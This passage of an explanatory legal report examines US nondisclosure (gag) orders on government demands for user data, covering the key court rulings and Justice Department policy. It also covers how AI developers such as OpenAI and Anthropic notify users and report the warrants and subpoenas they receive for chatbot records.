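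The judge who signed the order on May 6, 2005 let the government delay notice to Warshak for 90 days, until August 4. The government didn't write to him until May 31, 2006, almost ten months late, and it had not asked for an extension. It later conceded that it had violated the Act. NuVox could not tell him in the meantime, because its gag order had no end date. If the gag order had also lasted 90 days, NuVox could have told him in August 2005.

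The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant to obtain the content of emails, and that the Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government obtain them without one. The court still let prosecutors use Warshak's emails, because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

An agency with a warrant owes the user no notice, so it has no notice to delay under subsection (a). The ruling gave users a stronger safeguard before a search, because investigators now had to show probable cause, but as a side effect users lost the guaranteed notice afterwards that came with the earlier kind of demand.

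The decision technically applies in only four states, according to Reason's *Actually, We Think You Do Need a Warrant*. Its practical reach is wider because a provider that insists on a warrant for content, as OpenAI does, can require one from agencies anywhere in the country.

Delayed notice could become more important again for chatbots, because two parts of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning fit chatbots less well than email. The court stressed that NuVox was an intermediary, not the intended recipient of Warshak's messages, but a chatbot user writes to the developer's own system. The court also suggested that users might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their emails, and AI developers do scan chats for misuse.

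A civil regulator that cannot get warrants would have the most reason to make these arguments. If it won, it could try to subpoena chats and delay the notice under subsection (a). Users would have less protection against the demand, but the regulator would eventually have to tell them about it.

### One investigation on two timelines

Suppose investigators in the warehouse case could choose between a grand jury subpoena with delayed notice and a warrant with a one-year gag order. Suppose also that the developer counts as a remote computing service and would comply with either.

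| Date | Subpoena with delayed notice | Warrant with a gag order |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 2026 | The chief prosecutor certifies that notice may have an adverse result. The developer receives the subpoena. | A judge signs the warrant and finds reason to believe that notice will have an adverse result. The developer receives both orders. |
| June 2, 2026 | The first 90 days end, and the government gets an extension. | The gag order continues. |
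| August 31, 2026 | The extension ends. The government must send the man the subpoena and an explanation. | The gag order continues, and the government owes the man nothing. |
| March 4, 2027 | The man has known for about six months. | The gag order expires. The developer may tell the man, but nobody has to. |

With the subpoena, the developer could tell the man on March 5, because the certification postpones only the government's own notice. To prevent this, prosecutors would also need a gag order, and the CCIPS model application for content includes requests for both. Subsection (b) allows a gag order in such a case "to the extent that" the government may delay its notice. Arguably, then, the gag order should end with the delay, on August 31. A gag order that accompanies a warrant is not tied to a delay in this way, because the government has no notice to delay.

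Prosecutors could also try to extend the gag order that accompanies the warrant. Under federal policy, they may ask for another period no longer than the first, with any new facts that support it. A second full year would last until March 4, 2028. Because the total would exceed 18 months, a supervisor would have to approve the application in writing unless a target is abroad or a fugitive.

If federal prosecutors close the case early, they must immediately consider whether the gag order still has a purpose. If it doesn't, they must end it and make sure the developer knows. The policy doesn't require them to notify the user, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who might well handle a local arson plot.

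### What a gag order hides

Subsection (b) protects the "existence" of a warrant, subpoena or court order. Read literally, that covers only the fact that the provider has received a particular demand. The provider can't publish what the demand contains either, since that would reveal that it exists. But the man's chats and the flaw in the model predate the warrant, and subsection (b) does not make them secret. Section 2702 may still restrict the developer from quoting the chats.

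Judges do not always keep to the statute's wording when they draft these orders.

| Order | What the provider may not disclose | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| CCIPS model order | The existence of the application, the order or "the investigation" | The court permits disclosure |
| Order to NuVox, 2005 | The existence of the application, the order or "this investigation" | The court permits disclosure |
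| Order to Twitter, 2023 | The "existence or contents" of the warrant | 180 days pass, unless the court extends the order |
| Order that prosecutors attached to a subpoena to X, 2024 | The existence of the attached subpoena | One year passes |

The NuVox order matches the CCIPS model almost word for word, so prosecutors probably copied the model. Where the model application invokes section 2705(b), it requests secrecy only for the existence of "this order", but the accompanying draft order also covers the application and the whole investigation. Subsection (b) does not mention investigations, so including the investigation seems to go beyond what the subsection authorizes.

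The broader wording could matter a great deal to an AI developer. Suppose the developer's own staff had found the warehouse chats and called the police, so they knew about the investigation before any demand arrived. An order that covered only the warrant would leave them free to mention the investigation, but one that covered the investigation would forbid them to disclose something they had not learned from the warrant.

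During the federal investigation into efforts to overturn the 2020 election, Twitter received a warrant for Donald Trump's account and an order not to disclose the warrant. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *In re Sealed Case* (2023), noting that it restricted only information Twitter had obtained through its involvement in the investigation. The company could still speak publicly about the investigation and raise general concerns about warrants and nondisclosure orders.

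Adding the word "contents" to a gag order usually makes little difference while the warrant is secret. It matters more once people know the warrant exists, because the provider still can't say what the government asked for. Courts can narrow a gag order to a single detail when the rest no longer needs protection. In June 2023, after more about the investigation had become public, the government proposed letting Twitter tell Trump about the warrant's existence and contents. The judge agreed and extended the order for another 180 days, but only to keep the case agent's identity secret.

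The order that X received was narrow in a different way, because it required each company to hide only the subpoena that company had received. But a magistrate judge in Washington had addressed it to the "recipient of the attached subpoena", so for a year prosecutors could attach copies to subpoenas for any number of companies in one investigation. The D.C. Circuit overturned the order in 2025 because the judge had left prosecutors to decide whether disclosing each subpoena would do harm.

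## How courts review and limit nondisclosure orders

Under the Act, only a judge can impose a gag order, but the judge usually hears only from the prosecutor. The prosecutor applies ex parte, meaning without the provider or the user taking part, and often supplies a draft of the order. In federal court, the application typically goes to a magistrate judge, who handles warrants and other early steps in a case. The court keeps the file under seal, and the provider learns of the gag order when it arrives with the demand.

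When nobody is there to object to a nondisclosure order, a judge can miss mistakes in it. A federal judge barred Twitter from disclosing the warrant for Donald Trump's account partly on the ground that he would "flee from prosecution", although Trump had already announced that he was running for president again. Smith, Cooney and colleagues, defending the order for the government in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2024), explained that prosecutors had included flight in their draft order by mistake and that their application never mentioned it. After Twitter challenged the order, the judge upheld it because of other dangers.

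Twitter, now called X, asked the Supreme Court to review that case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), by its lawyers Varghese, Barnet and colleagues, cited a 2022 House of Representatives report in which experts generally agreed that getting a gag order had become a "box-checking exercise". The lawyers were arguing for a client, but the flight finding is a good example of what the experts meant.

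### How a provider contests an order

A provider that objects to a gag order often starts by calling the prosecutor. Varghese and colleagues report that Twitter regularly negotiated changes this way, and that the government often agrees to narrow or drop an order that a provider questions. If talks fail, the provider can ask the court to cancel or modify the order, and appeal if the court refuses.

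The provider argues at a disadvantage because the judge may rely on evidence the provider cannot see. It also has little information for choosing which orders to fight, since a typical order repeats the dangers listed in the statute without explaining why they apply. Large providers receive thousands of these orders. A lawsuit is expensive, and a provider that withholds records while it argues risks a fine for contempt.

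A provider's appeal may also go undecided because the gag order expires before the court rules, and courts generally don't decide disputes that have ended. Varghese and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2021 appeal in the Second Circuit as an example. The D.C. Circuit avoids this problem by treating gag orders as disputes that are likely to recur but too short to litigate in full. It generally considers anything under two years too short, which covers nearly all gag orders.

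### A gag order for subpoenas that did not exist yet

On December 11, 2023, federal prosecutors in Washington applied for a gag order to cover the many subpoenas they expected to issue in one investigation over the next year, rather than any particular subpoena. They wanted to silence each recipient without going back to court. A magistrate judge granted the order the same day, and X later received it.

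Along with the gag order, the judge signed a separate order explaining how prosecutors could use it. Each time they attached the gag order to a subpoena, prosecutors had to determine for themselves that disclosure would lead suspects to evade arrest, destroy or encrypt evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardize the investigation.

The judge's own findings took up two lines. She found reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the subpoenas would result in flight, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses and serious jeopardy to the investigation. She considered a single order justified by the nature of the crimes, the number of subpoenas expected and the burden of separate applications.

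On January 5, 2024, prosecutors served X with a grand jury subpoena for records on two users' accounts and attached the gag order. X asked the district court to cancel the order, but the court refused, relying on evidence it mostly withheld from X. While X's appeal was pending, the government had the order lifted, so X was free to tell the users.

The D.C. Circuit ruled on the appeal anyway in *In re Sealed Case* (2025), partly because the government said it would probably seek similar orders again. The government also argued that X had no legal right to sue over a violation of section 2705(b). It raised this argument too late, but the judges were skeptical of it because it would mean nobody could ask a court whether a gag order complied with the Act.

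The court then held that the magistrate judge had not made the finding that section 2705(b) requires. A judge must have reason to believe that disclosing each subpoena the order covers will cause harm. She can assess an existing subpoena on current facts, but for one that prosecutors might issue eleven months later, she has to explain why the danger will still exist. By then the investigation might be public, or the suspect might be in custody or dead.

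The finding was even harder to make because prosecutors could use the order on any provider, for any account they considered relevant, including the accounts of people who had played only a minor part in the scheme. The magistrate judge had not explained why telling all of these people would cause harm.

The government did not claim that the judge had made the finding herself. It argued that the order was valid because she had required prosecutors to make the finding each time. The appeals court saw this as confirming the violation, because Congress had given that decision to the court and she seemed to have "outsourced" it.

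The judges called their holding narrow. They doubted that any order this broad could satisfy the Act, but they did not rule out a more limited order covering future subpoenas. They also saw no inherent problem with one order covering several existing subpoenas, if the judge has considered them all. They did not decide whether the order violated the First Amendment, or whether the district court should have let X see the government's evidence.

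Among federal trial judges, the ruling binds only those in Washington, and it does not make an ordinary gag order much harder to get. The warehouse case has one suspect and one warrant, so a judge could comply by finding that the man will probably threaten the friend who reported him. The ruling would matter more if prosecutors expected to find accomplices and wanted to silence every AI developer whose chatbot those people might have used. Prosecutors would then need to show a judge why telling each kind of user would do harm.

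### What the First Amendment requires

A gag order is a prior restraint because it forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. It is also a content-based restriction because it bars the provider from discussing a particular subject. Courts presume that such restrictions are unconstitutional and usually apply strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that it has a compelling interest, that the order is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive measure would work about as well.

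The Third Circuit applied this test in *In re Application of Subpoena 2018R00776* (2020). A cloud provider, which the court called ABC Corp. to protect the investigation, stored data for a business whose employee was under criminal investigation. In 2019, ABC Corp. received a grand jury subpoena and then a warrant for the employee's data, each with a gag order. The order on the subpoena lasted a year. The business went bankrupt, and ABC Corp. wanted to tell the court-appointed trustee about the demands because the trustee could assert the business's attorney-client privilege.

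The government asked for a more lenient test, arguing that information from a secret proceeding deserves less protection. The Third Circuit instead applied strict scrutiny and upheld the orders. It held that the government has a compelling interest in grand jury secrecy beyond keeping the suspect unaware of the investigation, because secrecy also protects witnesses and people whom the grand jury clears. It considered the orders narrow because ABC Corp. could still discuss government demands in general terms. As for the trustee, the judges wrote that they "cannot and will not assess the trustworthiness of a would-be confidante".

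The court's reliance on grand jury secrecy is open to criticism. The court acknowledged that a provider answering a grand jury subpoena is a witness, yet it justified silencing the provider by the purposes of Rule 6(e), which does not bind witnesses. Its case for the order would have been stronger if it had relied mainly on the dangers listed in section 2705(b), which the trial judges had also found.

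Three years later the D.C. Circuit reached the same result in the case about Trump's Twitter account, but it assumed without deciding that strict scrutiny applied. It noted that the Second Circuit had used a less demanding test for gag orders on national security letters, partly because the people those orders silence, unlike pamphleteers and filmmakers, do not customarily want to speak in public. An AI developer that regularly publishes reports on how people misuse its models could argue that it resembles pamphleteers and filmmakers more than a phone company does.

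The court said the government had an interest in protecting the integrity and secrecy of a continuing investigation. It considered this interest especially important because the suspected crimes involved an attempt to change the result of a presidential election. It stressed the order's 180-day limit and narrow subject when assessing whether the order was tailored to that interest.

Twitter replied that secrecy was pointless because the Justice Department had announced the investigation and the press had reported subpoenas to Trump's relatives and aides. The court answered that a search warrant differed from what was already public because it meant a judge had found probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in Trump's account. The judges had also read sealed evidence that disclosure would do harm. According to Smith and colleagues, that evidence described Trump's efforts to influence a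 separate investigation of his handling of classified documents, and violence that followed his publicizing the search of his home at Mar-a-Lago.

Twitter also offered to tell only one of the representatives Trump had appointed to handle his presidential records. The court rejected this for the same reason as the Third Circuit: judges should not have to vet the person a provider chooses to tell. But judges have sometimes allowed this kind of limited notice. In 2021, as Varghese and colleagues point out, a court in Washington let Google tell the *New York Times*'s in-house lawyer about a demand for reporters' email logs.

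Varghese and colleagues called the court's test strict in name only. They argued that every new warrant is new information, so the government could always claim an interest in hiding it. The government answered that the court had relied on specific evidence about Trump and had not adopted a general rule. If that is right, the decision does little to help prosecutors who offer only standard wording. An AI developer could accept the ruling and still ask what evidence supports the order it received.

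Twitter might have had a second argument, that the judge misapplied section 2705(b), but it raised this too late and the court did not consider it. The D.C. Circuit therefore decided only the constitutional question in 2023 and only the statutory one in 2025.

### Why Twitter had to hand over the records first

Twitter wanted to warn Trump while he could still try to block the search, so it refused to hand over the data until a court had ruled on the gag order. The warrant's deadline was January 27, 2023. On February 1 Twitter told prosecutors it would not comply yet, and the next day it asked the court to cancel or change the gag order. The government asked the court to hold Twitter in contempt.

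The district judge scheduled a hearing on the government's motion within days and set a slower schedule for Twitter's. On February 7 she found Twitter in contempt and gave it until 5 p.m. to comply. After that it would owe $50,000 for the first day, and the daily fine would double each day. Twitter finished complying 51 hours late, which the judge counted as three days, and owed $350,000. She rejected its challenge to the gag order on March 3. Twitter could not tell Trump about the warrant until June, four months after investigators got the data.

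On appeal, Twitter relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law requiring cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that a censor must go to court to justify a ban, that any restraint before the court rules must be brief and preserve the status quo, and that the court must rule promptly. Twitter argued that a gag order is a similar restraint, so preserving the status quo meant leaving the records with Twitter until a judge had heard both sides.

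The D.C. Circuit disagreed. A judge had considered the dangers listed in section 2705(b) before Twitter received its order, whereas the censors in *Freedman* could ban a film before any judge had looked at it. The court also treated the warrant and the gag order as separate orders with different legal standards. A trial judge may decide challenges to both together but doesn't have to delay a search while a provider argues about its right to discuss the search.

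Varghese and colleagues replied that review by a judge who has heard only the prosecutor can't replace a hearing with both sides, and pointed to the mistaken finding about flight. They also cited a Second Circuit ruling that applied *Freedman* to gag orders on national security letters. Smith and colleagues answered that FBI officials had imposed those orders without a judge, and that the "status quo" in *Freedman* referred to the restriction on speech, not the records.

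The government has the better reading of *Freedman*, which was about how long a censor may keep a film off the screen, but Twitter's practical argument is stronger. A user who learns of a search months later can't ask a court to stop it, so winning the right to tell the user is much less useful after the provider has handed over the data. The government says it can protect confidential material in other ways, such as having staff outside the investigation screen it, and that a defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude evidence. But the screeners still work for the government, and someone who is never charged won't have a trial in which to challenge the evidence.

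Four judges of the D.C. Circuit thought Trump should have had a chance to claim executive privilege, which protects a president's confidential communications, before the government got the data. They did not press for a rehearing, because he had not intervened after he found out. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024.

The same sequence would cause less trouble for an AI developer that wants to report an incident. Once the developer hands over a user's chats, it is too late to warn the user beforehand, but handing them over doesn't stop the developer from describing a flaw in its model later. A developer that mainly wants to publish a report can therefore comply with the warrant at once to avoid a contempt fine, then ask the court to narrow the gag order.

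### When the government's reasons stay sealed

Even after a gag order ends, the public may not be able to find out why a judge granted it. In September 2017 a grand jury subpoenaed Google for records of accounts belonging to Jason Foster, then chief investigative counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee. A magistrate judge barred Google from telling him. Courts granted one-year extensions every year from 2018 to 2021. The order expired in 2023, and Google told Foster that October.

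Empower Oversight, a watchdog group that Foster founded, asked a district court to unseal the government's applications for the gag order and its extensions. The group suspected that the Justice Department had used subpoenas to identify whistleblowers who were talking to Congress. The court released only routine passages on jurisdiction and legal standards.

In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit largely upheld that decision. Rule 6(e) requires courts to keep records relating to a grand jury sealed for as long as necessary to keep the grand jury's proceedings secret. The court held that an application for a gag order on a grand jury subpoena is such a record, so the public's usual right to see court records does not apply. As in Kelsie Kimberlin's case, grand jury secrecy outlasted the gag order, even though the investigation was over. Secrecy still protects people whom a grand jury investigated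 but did not charge, and it reassures future witnesses.

The court distinguished its 2020 decision in *In re Leopold*, which recognized a public right of access to applications for 2703(d) orders, though courts can still keep some of them sealed. Access therefore depends on whether the gag order is tied to a grand jury. In the warehouse case, if a detective obtained the warrant without a grand jury, someone who later sought the reasons for the gag order would have a better argument than Foster's group did.

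Google's disclosure to Foster and press reports about similar subpoenas were not enough to end the secrecy. The D.C. Circuit sent one question back to the district court, which must now consider whether to let the group rely on a report about these subpoenas by the Justice Department's inspector general. The inspector general published the report in December 2024, after the district court had ruled.

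The inspector general's report seems to show why applications for gag orders are worth reading. According to Empower Oversight's *Records Production Complete in Congressional Spying FOIA Lawsuit*, the inspector general found that prosecutors had justified the orders with general assertions instead of facts about the case, and had not told the judges that the subpoenas concerned members of Congress and their staff. Empower Oversight was a party to the case, but it was describing a published government report.

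Rosen and Sujeeth (2026) compare this decision with the one from July 2025 in *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*. They write that judges must now make more careful findings, but that the public may never see whether judges have made them. Rosen, a former federal prosecutor, and Sujeeth advise companies to challenge a gag order when it arrives, because they may not get a useful chance later. This gives an AI developer a reason to check early whether an order's wording would stop it from reporting a flaw.

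### How long the Justice Department lets orders last

The Act sets no maximum length for nondisclosure orders, so the main limit in federal cases is the Justice Department's own policy. Under Rosenstein's 2017 memo, prosecutors may ask for more than the usual year only in exceptional circumstances and with a supervisor's written agreement. He gave the example of a suspect living abroad who might travel if nobody alerted him.

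Besides requiring a supervisor to approve most extensions past 18 months, the Department of Justice added these rules in 2022:

- A supervisor must approve an application if the suspect probably already knows about the investigation.
- Initial orders and extensions of more than a year should almost always involve national security and a significant foreign connection. The office must report them to headquarters and review them at least annually.
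- Every office must regularly check whether its gag orders are still necessary.
- A prosecutor who closes a case but wants to keep a gag order needs a compelling reason and a supervisor's approval.

The one-year limit applies to each order, so extensions can keep a gag in place for longer. The gag order on Google lasted more than five years, although no extension exceeded a year. All four extensions came after the 2017 memo. Under the 2022 rules, a supervisor would have had to approve most of them, which might have helped, although supervisors work for the same department as the prosecutors who request the extensions.

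The 2017 memo also allows one gag order to cover several grand jury subpoenas, but only if the same facts justify secrecy for all of them. Prosecutors could hardly have known in December 2023 whether that would be true of subpoenas they had not yet written. But X could not have relied on the memo to overturn the order, because the memo is internal policy, like the department's guidance on cloud data.

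The policy appears to have remained in effect into 2026. In July, *Obtaining Evidence*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, still listed a section on gag orders under the Act. The department changed its rules on demands for journalists' records in April 2025, but those rules cover when prosecutors may seek the records, not how long a provider must keep a demand secret.

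### How many orders providers receive, and who fights them

Nobody seems to publish a national count of gag orders. Varghese and colleagues put the total at tens of thousands a year. The figures for individual companies are several years old and measure different things.

| Provider | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nearly 2,600 federal secrecy orders | 18 months to April 2016 |
| Meta | Gag orders accompanied 67% of government requests for user data | 2019 |
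| Google | More than 63,000 requests from US authorities, with or without gag orders | January to June 2023 |
| X | Thousands of gag orders a year | As of 2024 |

If Google's requests came with gag orders as often as Meta's did, Google would have received about 42,000 requests with gag orders in six months. This figure is rough because the two companies may receive different kinds of demands and one gag order can cover several subpoenas. Still, the estimate of tens of thousands a year does not seem exaggerated.

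AI developers receive far fewer demands than a company the size of Google. OpenAI counted 766 non-emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Even if most came with gag orders, its lawyers could read each order and question any that were too broad. Google would find it much harder to review every order.

None of the appeals described here concerned a chatbot, so they leave open Pfefferkorn's question of whether OpenAI has ever fought a gag order. X became part of an AI developer, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in March 2025, while its appeal over the year-long order was pending. But X had brought that challenge as a social media company, to protect its right to tell two users about a subpoena for their account records.

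The lack of a known case about chatbot records is weak evidence that AI developers never object. Prosecutors often settle objections privately, and courts often hear the remaining challenges under seal. The Third Circuit published its 2020 opinion without naming the provider, so an AI developer could challenge a gag order in an appeals court, and even win, without the public learning its name.

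## What AI developers may and do publish about government demands

A gag order normally stops a developer from revealing a particular demand, but not from publishing how many demands it receives. When the Third Circuit upheld the gag orders on ABC Corp., it noted that the company could still discuss government demands in general terms. No federal law requires a developer to publish totals of the demands it receives in ordinary criminal investigations, or to tell users that the police have their chats, so users depend on what each company has promised.

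### What developers promise to tell users

In the policy that took effect on January 1, 2026, OpenAI promises to notify users before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids notice. If a gag order forbids it, OpenAI promises to tell the user once the order expires. Pinterest also told Kelsie Kimberlin about her subpoena after a gag order expired, but it did so by choice, whereas OpenAI has committed to doing so.

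Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* contains nearly identical promises. Anthropic makes a shorter promise in its help pages. The company behind Grok now takes police requests under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI), and its guidelines for law enforcement contain no such promise.

| Company | Notice before disclosure | Exceptions, apart from a legal ban | Notice after a gag order ends |
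|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promised | Emergencies in which notice could cause danger; cases in which notice would be counterproductive, such as a compromised account | Promised |
| Anthropic | Notice promised, but with no commitment on timing | Emergencies, risk of harm to a child and other "rare exceptions" | No specific promise |
| Microsoft | Promised | Emergencies in which notice could endanger someone, for example in child exploitation investigations; hacked accounts | Promised, unless an exceptional circumstance remains |
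| SpaceXSI | No promise | None listed | No promise |

Google and Meta have long had policies much like Microsoft's. Both promise to notify users before disclosing their records, except in emergencies or when legally barred from doing so, and to notify them later if a gag order caused the delay.

SpaceXSI may still notify users in practice. The Grok page does not promise that it will, which is a little surprising because SpaceXSI's sister company, X, went to an appeals court for the right to tell two users about a subpoena.

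OpenAI's policy allows it to withhold notice from a user only if the law forbids notice or an exception applies. A detective's request for secrecy is not a legal ban. But the exception for "counterproductive" notice could be read broadly. OpenAI's example is a compromised account, where a message might reach the hacker instead of the owner. A prosecutor could argue that warning an arson suspect would also be counterproductive, and under the policy OpenAI decides whether it would be.

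OpenAI doesn't set a minimum number of days between telling the user and handing over the data. It could keep its promise by telling a user only a few hours beforehand, which would leave them little chance of finding a lawyer in time to challenge the demand.

Anthropic promises to notify users of government demands for their records unless it believes the law prohibits notice or a rare exception applies. When a gag order expires, so does the legal ban, and Anthropic would then presumably tell the user. An explicit commitment to do so would be stronger, because late notice takes work. The company has to record when each order ends, check whether prosecutors have extended it, and find a user who may have closed the account by then.

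If the developer in the warehouse case followed OpenAI's policy, it would have to stay silent while the gag order lasted and would write to the man in March 2027, unless prosecutors had extended the order. The policy also allows notice of a preservation request "when circumstances warrant", but they would be unlikely to warrant it for a suspected arsonist.

Users of other companies' apps are in a weaker position. When a government wants data on a business or API customer, Anthropic generally asks the agency to approach that customer first. Someone who uses a therapy app built on Anthropic's model therefore depends on the app company's policy, and a small company may not have one.

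Microsoft's rules for business customers matter to any AI developer that keeps its files on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. When an agency asks for a business customer's data, Microsoft always tries to send the agency to the customer instead. If a gag order applies, Microsoft tries to negotiate permission to tell a suitable person at the customer's company about the demand, and it will go to court if it thinks the law doesn't support the order.

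Law enforcement agencies worldwide sent Microsoft 190 requests about business customers in the second half of 2025. In 96 cases, the agency withdrew the request or went to the customer instead, or Microsoft rejected the request or had no data. Microsoft had to disclose content in 45 cases, but none of it came from a commercial, public sector or educational customer's Azure storage. So no law enforcement agency used Microsoft to read an AI developer's files on Azure without the developer's knowledge during that period. These figures exclude national security orders.

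### How many demands developers report

OpenAI publishes its totals every six months. The figures below come from its reports on the first half of 2024, the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total | Requests answered with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 | 24 |
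| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 | 54 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 | 209 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 | No figure on the summary page |

The total more than quadrupled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, then rose by a factor of about 2.6 in the next six months. Pfefferkorn had predicted something like this in October 2025, writing that once investigators learn that a company holds useful data and answers valid demands, other agencies follow. The numbers are still small for a service that had about 800 million weekly users when she wrote. Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumers in the second half of 2025, nearly 90 times as many as OpenAI.

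OpenAI supplied data in response to 77% of content requests in the second half of 2024 and 83% a year later. For non-content requests, the rate fell from 75% to 65%. OpenAI supplied data for one of the ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025.

These rates don't measure how often OpenAI resists requests. A request that produced no data might have been invalid, the agency might have withdrawn it, or OpenAI might have found no matching account. Microsoft reports separately that it rejected 20.6% of its consumer requests and found no data for another 13%. Without a similar breakdown from OpenAI, readers can't tell whether it refused the nine emergency requests on principle or had no data to send.

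Anthropic receives far fewer demands. It reported one non-content request in the second half of 2024, for which it provided no data, and no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025. Its figures for the second half of 2025 were higher:

| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests answered with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
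| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

This was still the newest report on government requests on Anthropic's transparency page (2026), which was last updated on July 23. The page already had figures for the first half of 2026 on other subjects, including the number of banned accounts (11.4 million).

Anthropic provided data for 35% of non-content requests in that half-year, compared with 65% for OpenAI. With only 20 requests, a few badly drafted subpoenas could explain the gap. Anthropic also counts the accounts that requests covered, while OpenAI counts the accounts it disclosed data about. OpenAI's table has no line for preservation requests, so readers can't compare the companies on those.

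Neither company's table separates US demands from foreign ones, so the 75 content requests that OpenAI received in late 2025 may include some from foreign courts. A US judge could not have covered those requests with a gag order under section 2705(b).

### What the totals leave out

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for the second half of 2025 don't include the number of gag orders or of notices sent to users, so readers can't check whether the companies kept their promises to notify users.

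OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 requests in that half-year, but its published table does not show how many of them came with gag orders or how many users were warned. Its policy would have required it to warn nearly all of the affected users beforehand if there were no gag orders, but it could not have warned anyone if all 62 requests came with one.

The same problem arises later, when gag orders expire. Suppose 50 of the 62 requests came with one-year orders that expired during 2026. OpenAI should then have sent about 50 late notices, or fewer if some orders were extended or exceptions applied. To check, a reader would need the number of expired orders and the number of notices sent. A user who never received a notice can't report the lapse, because he doesn't know that anyone asked for his data.

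Companies can collect at least some numbers on gag orders. Meta disclosed the share of its government requests that came with gag orders in 2019, and Microsoft counted its secrecy orders for its 2016 lawsuit. Like a total of warrants, a total of gag orders doesn't identify an investigation unless the company receives so few demands that a suspect could guess that one was about them.

EFF has asked chatbot companies to give users advance notice of government demands for their data, to publish regular totals of those demands, and to fight bulk orders in court. A bulk order demands data on everyone who did a certain thing, so a company could count it as a single request even if it exposed thousands of people. EFF also wants the totals to list bulk orders separately.

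In late 2025, OpenAI answered 62 content requests by disclosing data about 84 accounts. If each request exposed at least one account, no single request can have exposed more than 23, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have handed over the chats of a large crowd in that period. An agency could still have asked for such chats, since 13 content requests produced no data.

### How the ChatGPT warrant became public

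The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data shows how little the total number of demands reveals about any one of them. Homeland Security agents had been trying since 2019 to identify someone they believed helped run at least 15 dark web forums, some of which contained child sexual abuse material. The forums had at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *Precedent*.

Besides the question about Sherlock Holmes, the suspect had shown the undercover agent part of a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." that ChatGPT had written in the style of Donald Trump. Both exchanges were harmless, but together they could identify the suspect's account, because probably only one account had produced exactly that text.

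OpenAI answered the warrant with an Excel spreadsheet, but the agents did not need it. The suspect had also mentioned in the forum chats that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. Details like these led the agents to a man who had worked at a US air base in Germany.

A federal court in Maine unsealed the warrant in October 2025. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described it in *Forbes* the following week, on October 20. The public may have had only a short time to read the original. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* noted that the court appeared to have resealed the warrant, although the criminal complaint was still public. Gizmodo also reported that the agents had not asked for identifying information, but the Congressional Research Service's description of the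 warrant lists names and account credentials.

The warrant dates from September 2025, so it should be one of the 75 content requests in OpenAI's report for that half-year, but readers could not have identified it from the report's table. The public learned what investigators had asked for and how OpenAI had responded because a court unsealed the file and a journalist reported on it.

Pfefferkorn thought this warrant was properly limited because it sought one person and the agents had good evidence against him. She worried about a broader kind, which she called a reverse prompt warrant. Police would give the company some words and ask for every account that had typed them. Similarly, when police ask a search engine who looked up a street address, the results may include an arsonist along with party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

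Her questions about such warrants are mostly still open:

- Will judges approve them as readily as they have approved similar warrants for searches and locations, and will prosecutors look for the friendliest judge?
- Can OpenAI search all its stored chats for a phrase, and how far back?
- OpenAI requires a demand to identify the account "unambiguously". How will it apply that rule when a prompt matches many accounts?
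- Will it resist a warrant aimed at prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status?
- Will its chief executive's ties to the Trump administration affect how it responds?
- Could it change its systems so that it was unable to comply?

In her March 2026 follow-up, Pfefferkorn advised AI developers to refuse overbroad demands early, pointing to Google's experience with geofence warrants. She recalled that after Google began complying, these grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

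Courts have some precedent for limiting reverse prompt warrants. According to Best Lawyers, the Colorado Supreme Court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that people have a privacy interest in their Google search history and that a search involves free expression. The decision binds only Colorado's courts, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to prompts, which are usually longer and more revealing than searches.

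A company can also fight a demand for years without the public knowing. In 2023 the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad" and fought it in a sealed case. The dispute became public when records were unsealed in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). If an AI developer were fighting a reverse prompt warrant under a similar seal, its users might not learn of it for three years.

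More cases have become public since the ChatGPT warrant. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, predicted "a lot more warrants" like it in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). Requests to OpenAI for user content nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, although the company's figures don't show how many came from federal investigators.

In a later case, the FBI obtained a warrant in January 2026 for the Grok chats of a man suspected of harassing a couple he knew. It received the prompts behind roughly 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. Agents also allege that he used Grok to write a complaint about the husband to the husband's employer.

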